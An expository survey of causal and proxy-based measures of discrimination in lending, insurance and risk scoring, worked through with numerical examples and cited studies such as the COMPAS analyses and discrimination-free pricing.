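DE has a minus sign because it is the direct effect of the reverse change, from Black to White. The formula holds for any decision rule because the intermediate terms cancel. For example, suppose a lender approves 65 per cent of White applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants. If the Black applicants had been White but had kept their family backgrounds, the lender would have approved 60 per cent of them. If they had also kept their actual neighbourhoods, it would have approved 45 per cent. The drop from 65 to 60 is the spurious part (−5), the drop from 60 to 45 is the indirect part (−15), and the drop from 45 to 40 is the direct part (−5).

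A gap can be entirely spurious, meaning that the attribute doesn't cause any of it. In another of Zhang and Bareinboim's examples, a company hires only people with a higher education, and education makes people less religious. Believers do far worse in hiring than non-believers, but the direct and indirect effects of religion are both zero. Zhang and Bareinboim still regard a spurious gap as a possible form of discrimination, and they give redlining as an example of one that arises through common causes.

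The split also shows which remedy would narrow a gap most. In a simulation by Zhang and Bareinboim, a gap of 35 percentage points would fall to 31 points without the indirect part, 28 without the direct part and 12 without the spurious part.

To make this split, an analyst needs to sort the variables into four groups: the attribute, the common causes of the attribute and the decision, the mediators, and the decision. Zhang and Bareinboim call the resulting graph the standard fairness model. It has arrows from the attribute and the common causes to both the mediators and the decision, and from the mediators to the decision. Plečko and Bareinboim use it as a template because it requires fewer assumptions than a full causal graph. The model is compatible with any data on these variables, so an analyst can never use the data to detect a sorting mistake.

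Plečko and Bareinboim want to measure how much of a gap comes from mechanisms that business necessity does not excuse. If business necessity covers income but not neighbourhood, a single indirect effect would combine the two paths, so the analyst has to measure them separately.

### What each criterion forbids

*Counterfactual fairness* does not distinguish between paths. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision rule fair if, for every person, the decision would have had the same probability distribution if the person's protected attribute had been different. In notation, for a person with attribute a and feature x,

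P(Y(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

On both sides, x is the feature value observed for the actual person, but the feature can change when the attribute does. To check the condition, an analyst infers the person's unobserved background from the data, changes the attribute, and recalculates everything the attribute influences. In the linear model with α = −10 and λ = 2, a Black applicant whose area is rated 4 points below the baseline must have a noise term of +6. As a White applicant, this person would live in an area rated 6 points above the baseline and score 12 instead of −8. The rule is therefore unfair by this condition, even though it never uses race.

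The same check finds unfairness in the lender whose two effects cancelled. Suppose that every Black applicant in a highly rated area would also have lived in one if White. These applicants have a 95 per cent chance of approval and would have had an 80 per cent chance if White, so they gain 15 points. Half of the Black applicants in other areas would have lived in a highly rated one if White, so their chance would have been 55 per cent instead of 45, a loss of 10 points. Kusner and colleagues reject tests based on average effects because a rule could pass while strongly favouring half of the people and disadvantaging the other half.

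*Path-specific fairness* forbids only the effects that pass along paths judged unfair. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, give the example of hiring for construction work. It is fair for sex to affect the decision through a strength test, but not directly or through the number of children an applicant has. For an accounting job, the path through the strength test might be unfair too. To measure the forbidden effect, the analyst changes the attribute along the unfair paths and keeps its original value along the others. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out that path-specific fairness is the same as counterfactual fairness if every path is unfair.

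The criteria give these verdicts on the lender that ignores race and on the one that adds 15 points:

| Criterion | A → X → Y only (gap −15) | With the 15-point bonus (gap 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal approval rates | fails | passes |
| Counterfactual fairness | fails | fails |
| Path-specific, only the direct path unfair | passes | fails |
| Path-specific, only the path through X unfair | fails | fails |

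The simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only variables that the attribute does not influence. This allows causes of the attribute as inputs, as does the definition that Chockler and Halpern criticised with the example of parents' religion. Kusner and colleagues reply that such a cause, for instance the race of an applicant's mother, should also count as a protected attribute.

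A lender can also keep a feature and remove the attribute's influence from it. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one race also like red cars but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. Pricing on car colour while ignoring race, an approach called unawareness, overcharges them and so introduces unfairness where there was none. In a linear model, including race in the regression solves the problem, because the insurer can work out how aggressive a driver is from car colour and race together.

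Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, apply this kind of correction to chosen paths. In the linear example, the lender would add 10 points to each Black applicant's neighbourhood rating before using it. They criticise the repair by Kilbertus and colleagues, which cancels a proxy's whole influence, for discarding differences between neighbourhoods that are unrelated to race. They tested their method on Berkeley admissions data to which they had added a bias against women. A model using sex and department predicted 71.6 per cent of the biased decisions correctly, compared with 67.9 per cent using only the allowed path and 67.1 per cent with their correction.

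Kusner and colleagues used data on 21,790 US law students to measure how much accuracy a model loses by meeting their criterion. They predicted first-year grades from university grades and an entrance test. The typical error was 0.873 when the model also used race and sex, and 0.894 when it left them out. Two models that used only estimates of factors that race and sex did not influence had errors of 0.918 and 0.929. In a simulation of the same students, changing race shifted the predictions of the model that left out race and sex. Sex had little effect on the grades and test scores (α was close to zero), so changing it hardly shifted the predictions and the model passed for sex.

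### Unmeasured common causes

We never observe Y(0, X(1)) for anyone, because no applicant is treated as White while living where they would have lived as a Black applicant. Even a perfect experiment can't show it. To calculate average effects from ordinary data, analysts make three assumptions, which Yan and colleagues list in their current form:

- *Consistency*: the decision we observe is the one the person would have received if somebody had set the attribute and the feature to their actual values.
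- *Sequential ignorability*: among people with the same recorded background, no hidden common cause links the attribute, the feature and the decision, and the feature a person would have had under one attribute value tells us nothing more about the decision under the other.
- *Overlap*: both groups include people with each relevant background and feature value.

The second assumption is the hardest to defend. Suppose a loan officer decides purely on parental wealth, which the auditor's data do not include. Half of each racial group has wealthy parents, and the officer approves 80 per cent of them and 30 per cent of the rest. Race and neighbourhood have no effect on the decision. But wealth and race both affect where people live:

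| Share living in highly rated areas | Wealthy parents | Other parents |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 90% | 50% |
| Black applicants | 70% | 10% |

In highly rated areas, Black applicants are more likely than White applicants to have wealthy parents, so the officer approves 74 per cent of Black applicants and 62 per cent of White applicants. Pearl's formulas, applied to the recorded data, give a direct effect of +9 points and an indirect effect of −7 points, although both true effects are zero.

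A lender that audits its own software can avoid this error because it knows every input to the decision. But it also has to establish why the groups live in different neighbourhoods, so it can know the feature's weight exactly and still be unsure about α.

Nabi and Shpitser suggest three options when a hidden cause makes the effect impossible to calculate. An auditor can try to measure the hidden cause, calculate a range for the effect, or estimate the effect along a larger set of paths that includes the unfair one. The last option gives an upper limit only if all the paths affect the outcome in the same direction. Nabi and Shpitser reject the approach in *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination*, which deletes arrows until the effect can be calculated, as "redefining success".

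Some path-specific effects can't be calculated even when there are no hidden causes. Suppose race affects neighbourhood and credit history, neighbourhood also affects credit history, and the score uses both. If only the path from race through neighbourhood and credit history to the score is unfair, measuring the effect along that path requires a person to have two neighbourhoods at once, one that shapes the credit history and another that enters the score. Pearl shows that data cannot in general determine this effect.

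### Ranges and the COMPAS scores

*Partial identification* replaces a single estimate with the range of values that fit the data and the assumptions. Even if we knew that 65 per cent of a population would get loans if everyone were White and 50 per cent if everyone were Black, we wouldn't know how many people would lose a loan by being Black. The answer is 15 per cent if nobody would gain one, and 50 per cent if the two groups of approved people overlapped as little as possible. Yan and colleagues derive such ranges for harm along each path, and narrow them using people's recorded characteristics.

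Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, applied the idea to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. They used scores from Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained, and counted a score above 5 as high. They built one causal graph for each protected attribute, using a causal discovery program and their own assumptions, such as that prior offences cannot affect race. They then generated 4,000 sets of hidden causes and decision rules compatible with the graph and the data, and reported the middle 95 per cent of the resulting effects.

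The table shows how many percentage points each part contributes to the gap in the rate of high scores. The signs of the direct effects are reversed so that the three parts add up to the gap.

| Comparison | Observed gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American defendants against all others | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Over 30 against under 30 | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
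| Men against women | 6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

The direct and indirect effects of race are zero because the graph contains no directed path from race to the score, not because they were measured. The spurious part therefore has to equal the whole observed gap, which is why its range is so narrow. The method has more to estimate for age and sex, and those results are much less certain. Rho and colleagues also estimate the direct effect of being over 30 averaged over all defendants, and get a range of −0.4 to 9.8 points, so even its sign is uncertain.

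On this graph, COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness for race despite a 25-point gap. Nabi and Shpitser had analysed the same county's data with a graph in which race affects the score both directly and through prior convictions. They compared only Black and White defendants, and approximated the COMPAS score with a model that did not use race. They estimated that the direct effect of race roughly doubled the odds of a high score (odds ratio 2.1) and concluded that the tool was severely discriminatory.

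Rho and colleagues acknowledge that a different discovery program could have produced a different graph. They also argue that the spurious effect of race is unfair, because the score might draw on information such as a defendant's zip code. But if race influences where people live, as in the redlining chain, the part of the gap that passes through zip code is an indirect effect, and the scores would no longer satisfy counterfactual fairness.

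## How strongly a feature must stand for the attribute to count as a proxy

Every measure in the last section needs a causal graph. An auditor who has only a model and some data can instead ask how well a feature reveals the protected attribute and how much the model relies on that feature. Most definitions of a proxy combine the two answers, but they differ on how strong each link has to be and on whether it matters why the model relies on the feature.

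### Capacity, use and impact

Tschantz breaks the rival definitions of a proxy into elements. *Capacity* is how accurately the feature X can recreate the attribute A. *Use* means that X helps determine the decision Y. *Impact* means that the decisions end up associated with A. *Capacity-induced use* means that the model uses X because X can recreate A. A lender that uses neighbourhood ratings in a segregated city meets the conditions for capacity and use, and usually for impact. Whether the use is capacity-induced depends on why the ratings help predict repayment.

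Some writers call a feature a proxy if it can stand for the attribute, even if the decision doesn't use it. Kilbertus and colleagues also require that the decision use the feature, which they test by setting the proxy to different values. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, has a policy of bringing cases only where the final decisions are also affected.

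A feature's capacity to stand for an attribute is a matter of degree and varies with the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that is unrelated to race worldwide, strongly related to it in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta. If a company sells its hiring software worldwide but most of its customers are in Atlanta, it is unclear which population should count. Capacity also depends on which other features are known. The language people speak at home predicts whether they are immigrants much better when combined with the country they live in. An auditor who tries enough populations and combinations of features can find some link between almost any feature and any attribute, a practice Tschantz calls "proxy fishing".

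Even a strong association with an attribute may not make a feature a proxy for it. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant is associated with race, but a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia because the variant causes the disease. Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race when it is used this way, however strong the association.

### Why the feature predicts the outcome

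In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) call a neutral practice proxy discrimination only if it is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it disadvantages the protected group. For a predictive model, this means X predicts the true outcome T because A is linked to both. The definition excludes the sickle-cell test.

Their main example is a life insurer whose model sets higher premiums for members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Members are more likely than other people to have a family history of these cancers, so membership predicts claims.

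Suppose that 40 per cent of people with a variant make a claim, compared with 10 per cent of people without one. Suppose also that half of the group's members have a variant, compared with 1 per cent of other people. Then 25 per cent of members make a claim, compared with about 10 per cent of non-members. Among people with a variant, members and non-members both have a 40 per cent chance of claiming, so membership no longer predicts claims. Membership is therefore a proxy for genetic risk. Among Black customers, however, members are still more likely to claim than non-members. By Prince and Schwarcz's definition, the insurer does not discriminate by proxy against Black customers, although they pay more on average.

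Prince and Schwarcz call the link with race in this example "fortuitous". The link would appear in any large sample, but it contributes nothing to the prediction. The higher prices for Black customers could still count as disparate impact, a broader category that includes proxy discrimination.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* draws the distinction as causal graphs. Women tend to drive more safely than men and so make fewer claims. If an insurer can't measure how carefully people drive, its model may use part-time work to identify women, and the graph is part-time work ← sex → care → claims. Now suppose education improves people's vocabulary and job performance, and also makes them less religious. An employer that scores the vocabulary of application letters will then disadvantage religious applicants. But vocabulary predicts job performance through the path vocabulary ← education → job performance,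 which does not pass through religion, so this is not proxy discrimination in Prince and Schwarcz's sense.

The same distinction applies to race-blind lenders. A neighbourhood rating might predict repayment because falling house prices leave owners of any race unable to sell. It might instead predict repayment because it identifies Black borrowers, who face discrimination at work and so lose their jobs more often. The rating is a proxy for race only in the second case, though the weight λ and the group gap could be the same in both.

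A firm can discriminate by proxy without knowing it, since its model may learn a predictive association during training. Prince and Schwarcz argue that this is almost inevitable when the law forbids the use of an attribute that predicts the outcome and no permitted data capture the same information more directly. Removing the obvious substitutes doesn't help much, because a model without genetic test results or family history can use television viewing, spending or location data instead. But if an attribute predicts the outcome only through something measurable, better data can reduce the problem. For example, an insurer that records how people drive has less reason to infer their sex.

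It is often hard to tell why a feature predicts an outcome. US car insurers use credit information, which predicts claims, and critics say it is a proxy for race and income. It might predict claims partly because poorer drivers are more likely to claim for small losses. Prince and Schwarcz think this is plausible but say much of the evidence supports another explanation, that people who are careful with money are also careful drivers. If that explanation is right, credit information has capacity, use and impact but is not a proxy in their sense.

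A test that adds the attribute to the model and checks whether the feature loses predictive power can also mislead. Tschantz describes two features that predict the outcome equally well. Ridge regression, a method that penalises large coefficients, gives each feature a coefficient of 0.5 when both are in the model and 1 when it is there alone. Each feature therefore looks like a proxy for the other, and we can tell which one is the proxy only from knowledge of the subject.

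### Looking inside the program

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, search a program's code for an intermediate result that is strongly associated with the attribute and influences the decision. Their method requires access to the code but not a causal graph or true outcomes, and it does not address why a feature predicts.

They explain the idea with decision trees, which are programs that decide through a series of yes-or-no questions. Three trees represent the banks described earlier. One bank uses race, another uses zip codes that identify race, and the third uses zip codes that don't. A fourth tree represents a bank that uses zip codes to identify race but hides the result by also offering loans to people who are unlikely to want them.

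In a hypothetical city with four areas of equal size, two are entirely White and two entirely Black, and half of each group is interested in borrowing. The fourth bank can equalise its offers by approving interested applicants in White areas and uninterested ones in Black areas.

| Who gets an offer | Intermediate result | Association with race | Influence | Gap in offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | Race | 1 | 0.5 | 100 points |
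| Residents of the two White areas | Area is White | 1 | 0.5 | 100 points |
| Residents of one White and one Black area | Area is on the list | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Interested people in White areas, uninterested people in Black areas | Area is White | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last bank offers loans to half of each group, but if only interested people accept, every loan goes to a White borrower. Datta and colleagues use this case to argue that auditors need to see the code. An auditor without the code could still catch the bank by comparing only interested applicants, because the offer rates for the two groups then differ by 100 percentage points. The auditor would have to know to hold interest fixed.

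### Two thresholds

The association in the table is a form of normalised mutual information. It uses entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among four equally likely areas has two. H(X | A) is the uncertainty that remains about X once we know A, and H(X, A) is the uncertainty about the pair. The association is

d(X, A) = 1 − [H(X | A) + H(A | X)] / H(X, A).

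The association is 1 if each variable determines the other and 0 if they are independent. In the imaginary city, a person's area determines their race, so H(A | X) = 0. But knowing their race still leaves two possible areas, so H(X | A) = 1, and the association is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Whether the area is White has an association of 1 with race, because each determines the other.

Requiring the feature and the attribute to predict each other singles out the part of the feature that corresponds to the attribute. If only the last digit of a zip code predicts race, the whole code gets a low score and a program that extracts the last digit gets a high one. Tschantz points out that in a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, locker number predicts sex perfectly, but if each room has 64 lockers, the association between the two is only 1/7, because sex predicts locker number poorly. Datta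 and colleagues respond that a program can compute the changing room from the locker number, and that the changing room is then the proxy.

*Influence* is the probability that a decision changes when we replace one person's intermediate result with that of another person drawn at random and keep everything else the same. In the table, the replacement differs from the original half the time, and the decision changes whenever they differ, so the influence is 0.5.

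A program has *(ε, δ)-proxy use* if a single intermediate result has an association of at least ε with the protected attribute and an influence of at least δ on the program's output. Datta and colleagues don't automatically call proxy use discrimination. A person has to judge whether the use is acceptable, for instance because of business necessity.

### Why the code matters

Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use can have all of the following properties if it looks only at a model's inputs and decisions:

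- *Explicit use*: a model has proxy use if its decisions depend on A.
- *Preprocessing*: the model still has proxy use if it calculates A exactly from its other inputs instead of receiving it.
- *Dummy*: adding or removing an input that never affects the decision doesn't change the verdict.
- *Independence*: a model whose inputs are independent of A has no proxy use.

A small example shows the conflict. Let A be 0 or 1, let C be a fair coin flip coded 0 or 1, and let W be 1 if A and C differ and 0 if they match. A model that receives all three approves people whose A and C differ, so it has explicit use of A. If we remove A from its inputs, it can still compute A from C and W and then compare A with C as before. By the preprocessing property, it still has proxy use.

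But A and C differ exactly when W is 1, so the model would make the same decisions if it ignored the coin and approved everyone with W = 1. By the dummy property, a model that receives only W must then also have proxy use. Yet W alone is as random as the coin and reveals nothing about A, so by the independence property this model cannot have proxy use.

Datta and colleagues resolve this by applying the definition to the program's text. A program that reconstructs A has proxy use and one that reads W does not, even though both make the same decision about every applicant. This distinction makes sense if proxy discrimination is about how a decision-maker reasons, but it is hard to accept if proxy discrimination is about how people are treated.

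It also means that rewriting a program can change the verdict even when the program's decisions stay the same. Suppose the bank in the table that serves one White and one Black area checks each area separately, asking whether the applicant lives in the White one *or* lives in the Black one. The answer about the White area has an association with race of 0.21 and an influence of 0.31, so the bank now has some proxy use. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that someone could evade their method by restructuring the program.

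### Proxies in three datasets

Datta and colleagues tried the method on the Adult income data, treating a predicted income above $50,000 as an approved loan. They removed gender and trained a decision tree. The tree's first split was on the person's relationship to the head of the household, with possible values including "husband" and "wife". *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* counts 19,716 husbands in this dataset, all but one of them men, and 2,331 wives, all but three of them women.

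Datta and colleagues then used a repair procedure that replaces parts of the tree with constants until no intermediate result exceeds both thresholds. The procedure kept the question about relationships and removed one about education further down the tree, which made the relationship question less influential. A lender might well object to this repair, since education is the easier of the two features to justify. They say the ideal solution would be to remove the indications of gender from the relationship categories.

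Another dataset came from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about promotion exams for 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. The city discarded the results because too few minority candidates had qualified. The promotion rule as a whole had an association with race of 0.044, while the parts that chose lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. No minority candidate qualified for lieutenant, and only three did for captain. Datta and colleagues conclude that the cause of the dispute is visible in the parts but not in the overall result. But with so few candidates, differences this small are weak evidence.

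The last dataset describes 125 applicants for consumer credit in Japan. It came with an expert's rules, one of which was to reject unemployed, unmarried women. After Datta and colleagues removed gender and trained a decision tree, the whole model's association with gender was only 0.005. The tree's first question, about unemployment, had an association of 0.020, but they note that a lender could probably justify asking it.

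### Proxies made of several features

Datta and colleagues' search can miss a proxy whose parts are scattered through a program and have little influence individually. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, solve this problem for linear models. If the score is Y = λ₁X₁ + … + λₙXₙ, they consider every *component* of the form

P = s₁λ₁X₁ + … + sₙλₙXₙ,

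where each share s is between 0 and 1. A component can therefore include all of one feature's contribution, half of another's and none of a third's. They measure association by the squared correlation between P and A, and influence by the variance of P divided by the variance of Y.

Suppose neighbourhood contributes 3A + 4N to a score and car ownership contributes 2A − 2N, where N is how close a person lives to the city centre. Let A and N be uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. The association with A is 9/25 = 0.36 for the neighbourhood term and 4/8 = 0.5 for the car term. Half of the neighbourhood term plus the whole car term equals 3.5A, because the parts involving N cancel. This component has an association of 1, so it is a perfect proxy even though neither term alone is. Its influence is 12.25/29, or about 0.42.

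Finding the most influential component whose association with the protected attribute is above a given level is an optimisation problem, which a computer can usually solve or approximate in under a second. Yeom and colleagues also let the auditor exempt one feature. A proxy that includes this feature is acceptable if it stops being a proxy when the feature is removed, and if its association with the protected attribute is not much higher than the feature's own.

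They tested the method on the Strategic Subject List, which the Chicago police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. They didn't have the original model, so they fitted a linear one to the scores of 290,085 Black and White people. It used the same eight inputs and explained about 80 per cent of the variation. The strongest proxies for race were weak:

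| Minimum association with race | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest influence found | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

When they exempted gang membership, no remaining component had an association above 0.033.

Yeom and colleagues trained a regression to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities, using the 90 variables that remained after they removed those that directly measured race. The protected attribute was the difference between the percentages of Black and White residents. The single variable most closely linked to it had an association of 0.73, but a component made from 58 variables had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. An auditor who checked the variables one at a time would have underestimated how well the model could track race.

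Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, meaning that it varied 14.5 times as much as the final score, which was possible because other terms in the model cancelled most of the variation. Such a component probably doesn't matter much. A regression with many overlapping inputs can give them large weights with opposite signs, and quite different weights can produce nearly the same scores. As with the rewritten bank program, the proxy may then reflect how the model is written more than how it treats anyone.

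### A few revealing values

Correlation and mutual information are averages over a whole population, so they can miss a feature that reveals the attribute for only a few people. Sharma proposes a test based on a feature's most revealing values. The analyst divides the feature's range into regions, such as tenths of the population, and calculates the protected group's share of each region. If the largest share reaches a threshold, the feature counts as a proxy. The regions can't be too small, because a region of one person is always 0 or 100 per cent group members.

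A fixed threshold, such as 95 per cent, would treat groups of different sizes unequally. Let π be the group's share of the population, and let B be the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times more common the region is among members than among non-members. By Bayes' rule,

odds of membership in the region = B × π/(1 − π).

A 95 per cent share means odds of 19 to 1. If the group is half the population, the starting odds are 1 to 1, so B must be 19. If the group is 3 per cent of the population, they are 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031, so B must be about 614. A feature would need to be far more revealing to count as a proxy for a small group than for a large one.

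Sharma instead fixes B and lets the threshold vary with the size of the group:

threshold = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

| Group's share of population | Evidence needed for a 95% share | Threshold if B = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 37% |
| 20% | 76 | 83% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 99% |

Sharma ran tests on artificial data in which the group made up 20 per cent of the population. One feature had a value that only 1 per cent of people shared, and at the strongest setting 92 per cent of those people were group members. The feature's mutual information with the group was 0.014. A second feature had the same mutual information, but it rose gently with membership, and group members never made up more than 31 per cent of any tenth of the population. The rare value's AUC was 0.51, barely better than guessing.

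Similarly, in the Adult data, being born in the United States has higher mutual information with being Asian or a Pacific Islander than being born in China, India or Vietnam does. But Sharma's test picks out those three countries.

Lenders often don't know applicants' race and estimate it from surnames and addresses, which distorts the group shares they measure. If the estimate averages 0.9 for members of a group and 0.1 for non-members, a region that is 95 per cent members will appear to be 86 per cent, so the lender has to lower the threshold to compensate. This correction fails if the feature being tested also helped to produce the estimate, so these lenders can't reliably test features such as zip code, the standard example of a proxy.

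Instead of deleting a proxy, Sharma also suggests adding a correction calculated from the applicant's other features. In data on Californians' incomes, the test identified low educational attainment as a proxy for the census category "some other race", which covers 11.7 per cent of people in the data. One version of the correction reduced the largest share from 29 to 16 per cent and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that education added to the model.

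This result also depends heavily on B, which the lender chooses. Education counted as a proxy because Sharma set B at 3, which gives a threshold of 28 per cent. With B = 19, as in the artificial tests, the threshold would have been 72 per cent and education would have passed easily. Sharma suggests that lenders choose B by reference to features already agreed to be acceptable, such as credit scores, which would tend to protect existing practice. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace, funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

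### When almost everything reveals the attribute

Sharma's test measures only a feature's capacity to reveal the group, not whether or why a model uses the revealing values. It also examines one feature at a time, so several features can pass individually and still reveal the group together. But extending the test to combinations would be risky, because with enough features almost any attribute becomes predictable. Datta and colleagues make this objection to one-way measures of association, and warn that banning every set of inputs that predicts a protected attribute would rule out most machine-learned models.

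It seems clear that a feature's capacity to reveal an attribute isn't discrimination by itself. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* gives the example of photographs of faces, from which a computer can easily work out skin colour. A system can process these photographs without using skin colour to anyone's disadvantage. The paper therefore requires both capacity and use, even for the proxies it argues are direct discrimination under EU law.

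Requiring that a model use the feature excludes fewer models than one might expect, because many learning methods give at least a little weight to every feature with some predictive value. In most cases, the result then depends on the thresholds for association and influence, which have no natural values. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05, since a squared correlation of 0.05 is a correlation of about 0.22, which is not negligible. With an influence threshold of 0.05, the Chicago model contains a proxy for race if the association threshold is 0.03, but not if it is 0.05.

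Prince and Schwarcz's condition is less arbitrary because it depends on how the prediction works. But it is the hardest to check, and it excludes cases that many people would want to prohibit, such as an unnecessary vocabulary test that keeps out religious applicants. Tschantz concludes that a definition of proxy discrimination must either be artificially narrow or forbid nearly all classification, and doubts that the concept can separate permitted features from prohibited ones. Auditors can still use the concept to set priorities, starting with the features that reveal the most about a protected attribute or contribute the most to a group gap.

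## How much weight a rule may place on the feature

A rule may be allowed to use a feature and still give it too much weight. For example, a lender may have a good reason to consider neighbourhood but rely on it more heavily than that reason supports. A common proposal is to give a feature the weight it would get in a model that also includes the protected attribute. Leaving the attribute out usually changes the feature's weight because of omitted-variable bias.

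### Omitted-variable bias

Suppose the true outcome is T = bX + cA + noise, and an analyst predicts it from X alone. The regression then gives X the coefficient

b + cδ,

where δ is the slope from regressing A on X. The regression credits X with its own contribution, b, and also with as much of A's contribution as X can predict, cδ. The extra term is zero only if A adds nothing to the prediction or is uncorrelated with X.

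Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, apply this to loan officers who discriminate by race. The officers charge an interest rate of β₀ − x₁ − A, where x₁ is the applicant's salary and A is higher for White applicants. They ignore the zip code, x₂, which is higher for wealthier areas. A bank then trains a model to imitate their decisions, so the past decisions play the part of T. Assume that every variable has a mean of zero and a variance of one, that salary is unrelated to race and zip code, and that the correlation between race and zip code is r. If the bank includes race, the model reproduces the officers' rule. If the bank drops race, the model becomes

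β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂.

The bank now charges people more for living in poorer areas, which none of its officers did.

If half the applicants are White (A = 1) and half are not (A = −1), the officers charge White applicants 2 points less than others on the same salary. Under the model, zip codes average r for White applicants and −r for the rest, so the average gap is r × 2r = 2r². With r = 0.5, dropping race therefore narrows the gap from 2 points to half a point. But White applicants in poor areas then pay more than the officers would have charged them, and non-White applicants in wealthy areas pay less.

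Grabowicz and colleagues call this *induced discrimination*. A model induces discrimination through a feature if the feature is associated with the attribute and its influence in the model differs from its influence in the process the model imitates. They measure influence by changing the feature while holding the attribute fixed. Zip code had zero influence on the officers' decisions and has influence r in the model. The definition doesn't require race to affect where people live. It also counts decreases in influence, so a lender that deliberately cut a feature's weight to help a disadvantaged group would also be inducing discrimination, which seems a poor use of the term.

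### Averaging over the attribute

To prevent this, Grabowicz and colleagues include the attribute during training and remove it afterwards. The analyst fits a full model, m(x, a), which predicts T from the features and the attribute. For each applicant, the analyst then calculates what the model would predict for every possible value of the attribute, leaving the features alone, and averages the results using each group's share of the population:

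h(x) = Σ m(x, a) × P(A = a).

In the loan example, everybody gets the rate β₀ − x₁. Zip code has no weight, because it had none in the full model.

The idea predates its use in machine learning. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed a method to remove proxy effects while predicting better than a model without the contentious features, and illustrated it with data from a US system that selects unemployed people for re-employment services. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) describes that method as essentially the same as its own, for which it gives a probabilistic justification. It calls h(x) the *discrimination-free price*.

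They compare it with the unawareness price, which an insurer gets by predicting claims without the attribute:

u(x) = Σ m(x, a) × P(A = a | X = x).

The two formulas differ only in the last term. The unawareness price uses each group's share among people with feature x, which amounts to guessing each customer's group from x, while the discrimination-free price uses the same group shares for everyone.

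Suppose a health insurer's customers have the expected claims shown below. Half the customers are women and half smoke. Women make up 80 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers.

| | Women's expected claims | Men's expected claims | Unawareness price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 300 | 200 | 280 | 250 |
| Non-smokers | 200 | 100 | 120 | 150 |

The unawareness price for smokers is 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 200 = 280, and the discrimination-free price is 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 200 = 250. Smoking raises expected claims by 100 for either sex, but the unawareness price is 160 higher for smokers than for non-smokers. The extra 60 is the omitted-variable bias, which arises because being a woman adds 100 to expected claims and smokers are 60 percentage points more likely than non-smokers to be women.

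| Price | Weight on smoking | Women's average | Men's average | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 100 | 280 | 120 | 160 |
| Unawareness | 160 | 248 | 152 | 96 |
| Discrimination-free | 100 | 230 | 170 | 60 |

Eighty per cent of women smoke and 20 per cent of men do, a difference of 0.6, so the last two gaps are again λα, or 160 × 0.6 = 96 and 100 × 0.6 = 60. The full model also charges women 100 directly. Some regulators look for the excess weight by adding the attribute to a firm's model and checking whether the feature's coefficient changes.

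The correction makes prices somewhat less accurate. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between a customer's price and expected claims is 40 under unawareness and 50 under the discrimination-free price. If the insurer stopped using smoking and charged everyone 200, the difference would be 89, which illustrates Pope and Sydnor's point about banning features. The insurer also risks losing non-smoking men. They pay 150 but cost 100, so a competitor that could identify them would have a reason to lure them away.

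How much weight a feature keeps depends on why it predicts the outcome. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a native language that only one racial group speaks, in a place where language itself has little effect on claims. Language would have almost no weight in a model that included race, so it would have almost none in the discrimination-free price. Diabetes may also be more common in some racial groups, but it predicts health costs directly and so keeps most of its weight. So the method gives a graded answer, unlike the yes-or-no definitions in the last section.

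The discrimination-free price can also increase both the weight on smoking and the price gap between men and women. Suppose instead that women make up 20 per cent of smokers and 80 per cent of non-smokers. The unawareness prices are then 220 for smokers and 180 for non-smokers, because most smokers are men, whose lower claims offset most of the effect of smoking. The discrimination-free prices are still 250 and 150, so the weight on smoking rises from 40 to 100. On average, women would pay 24 less than men under unawareness and 60 less under the discrimination-free price, although their claims cost 40 more.

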